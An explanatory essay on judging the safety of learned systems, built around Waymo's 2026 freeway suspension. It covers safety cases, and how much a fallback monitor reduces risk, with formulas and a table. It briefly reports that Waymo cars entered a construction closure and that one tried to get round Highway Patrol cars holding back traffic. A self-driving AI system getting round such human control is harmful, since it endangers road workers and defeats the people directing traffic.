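On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas.

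This is consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets, and the company says it has too few freeway miles for a similar comparison. The recent incidents also caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as crashes anywhere. The cars that blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut would not have counted either, unless something hit them.

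A lack of injuries is weak evidence that entering closures is safe. If one entry in 20 hurt a road worker, there would still be a 60% chance that ten entries would hurt nobody. Regulators who relied on crash statistics might have to wait until several workers had been hurt. They can learn sooner from the entries themselves, which are more common than injuries. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) similarly notes that Waymo needed fewer miles to draw conclusions about minor collisions than about severe ones, because minor collisions happen more often.

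The suspension also shows how hard it is to apply old evidence to new software. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction. Waymo took corrective action and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the department said the cars kept entering construction zones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its past miles.

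### Safety cases

Waymo uses a safety case, completed before each release, to decide whether the release is safe enough. It uses crash data only after the release, to check whether the process worked. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

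In aviation or nuclear power, the safety argument for a system largely stays the same until the next design change, because engineers have a precise specification and a list of known hazards. Lee and colleagues say that this isn't true of modern AI systems. Developers discover some of a system's abilities only after training it, and often have no agreed right answers to test against. If the system relies on another company's model, that company may change it without notice. Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims in the safety argument to live measurements, so that a change in performance prompts a review. Their case study is of software that evaluates government tenders, so it doesn't test the approach on a machine that can injure people.

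A safety case can make the impossible test times more manageable by combining test results with the system's architecture. Burton notes that engineers can extrapolate better from a model's errors if they know how effectively other measures stop those errors from causing harm. If a learned component makes a dangerous error $\lambda$ times an hour, and its fallback fails to prevent harm in a share $q$ of those cases, then

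$$\text{rate of harm} = \lambda q.$$

Suppose a learned planner steers a warehouse robot, and a laser scanner with conventional software stops the robot if anyone is too close. The company wants to claim at most one dangerous collision in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, testing the whole robot to support that claim would take 30 million hours without a collision. But if the planner heads for a person at most once in 10,000 hours, and the scanner and brakes fail in at most one in 1,000 such cases, there will be at most one collision in 10 million hours on average. By the same rule, the company can support the planner's figure with 30,000 hours in which it never heads for a person, which would take 20 robots about two months. The company can support the figure for the scanner and brakes with component data and tests.

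These tests could use dummies, so the planner's errors would harm nobody. Because each figure has 95% confidence, the company can be at least 90% confident in their product, provided the tests resemble the work.

### Credit for a fallback

The scanner reduces the calculated risk only as far as the company can show how well it works. The table keeps the planner's dangerous error rate at one in 10,000 hours and varies what the company knows about the fallback.

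| Evidence about the fallback | Highest plausible $q$ | Rate of harm the company can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Component data and tests support 1 failure in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million hours |
| It worked in all of 300 trials | 1% | 1 in 1 million hours |
| It worked in all of 30 trials | 10% | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| None | 100% | 1 in 10,000 hours |

The physical equipment could be identical in all four rows. In the last row, the fallback may work perfectly, but the company can't claim any benefit from it.

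The evidence also has to come from situations where the planner fails, since these may be unusually hard for the fallback too. If dust interferes with both the planner's camera and the scanner, trials in clean air will make $q$ look too low.

The available evidence often supports claiming only a modest reduction in risk from adding a monitor to a learned component. The rule-based pedestrian monitor described earlier could plausibly miss 21% of the failures its rule covers, so a cautious safety case would claim only that the monitor makes harm from those failures about five times rarer.

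How much human fallbacks reduce risk can be just as uncertain. If Waymo had estimated $q$ for its remote staff from the smaller power cuts, it would have missed the effect of the backlog in San Francisco.
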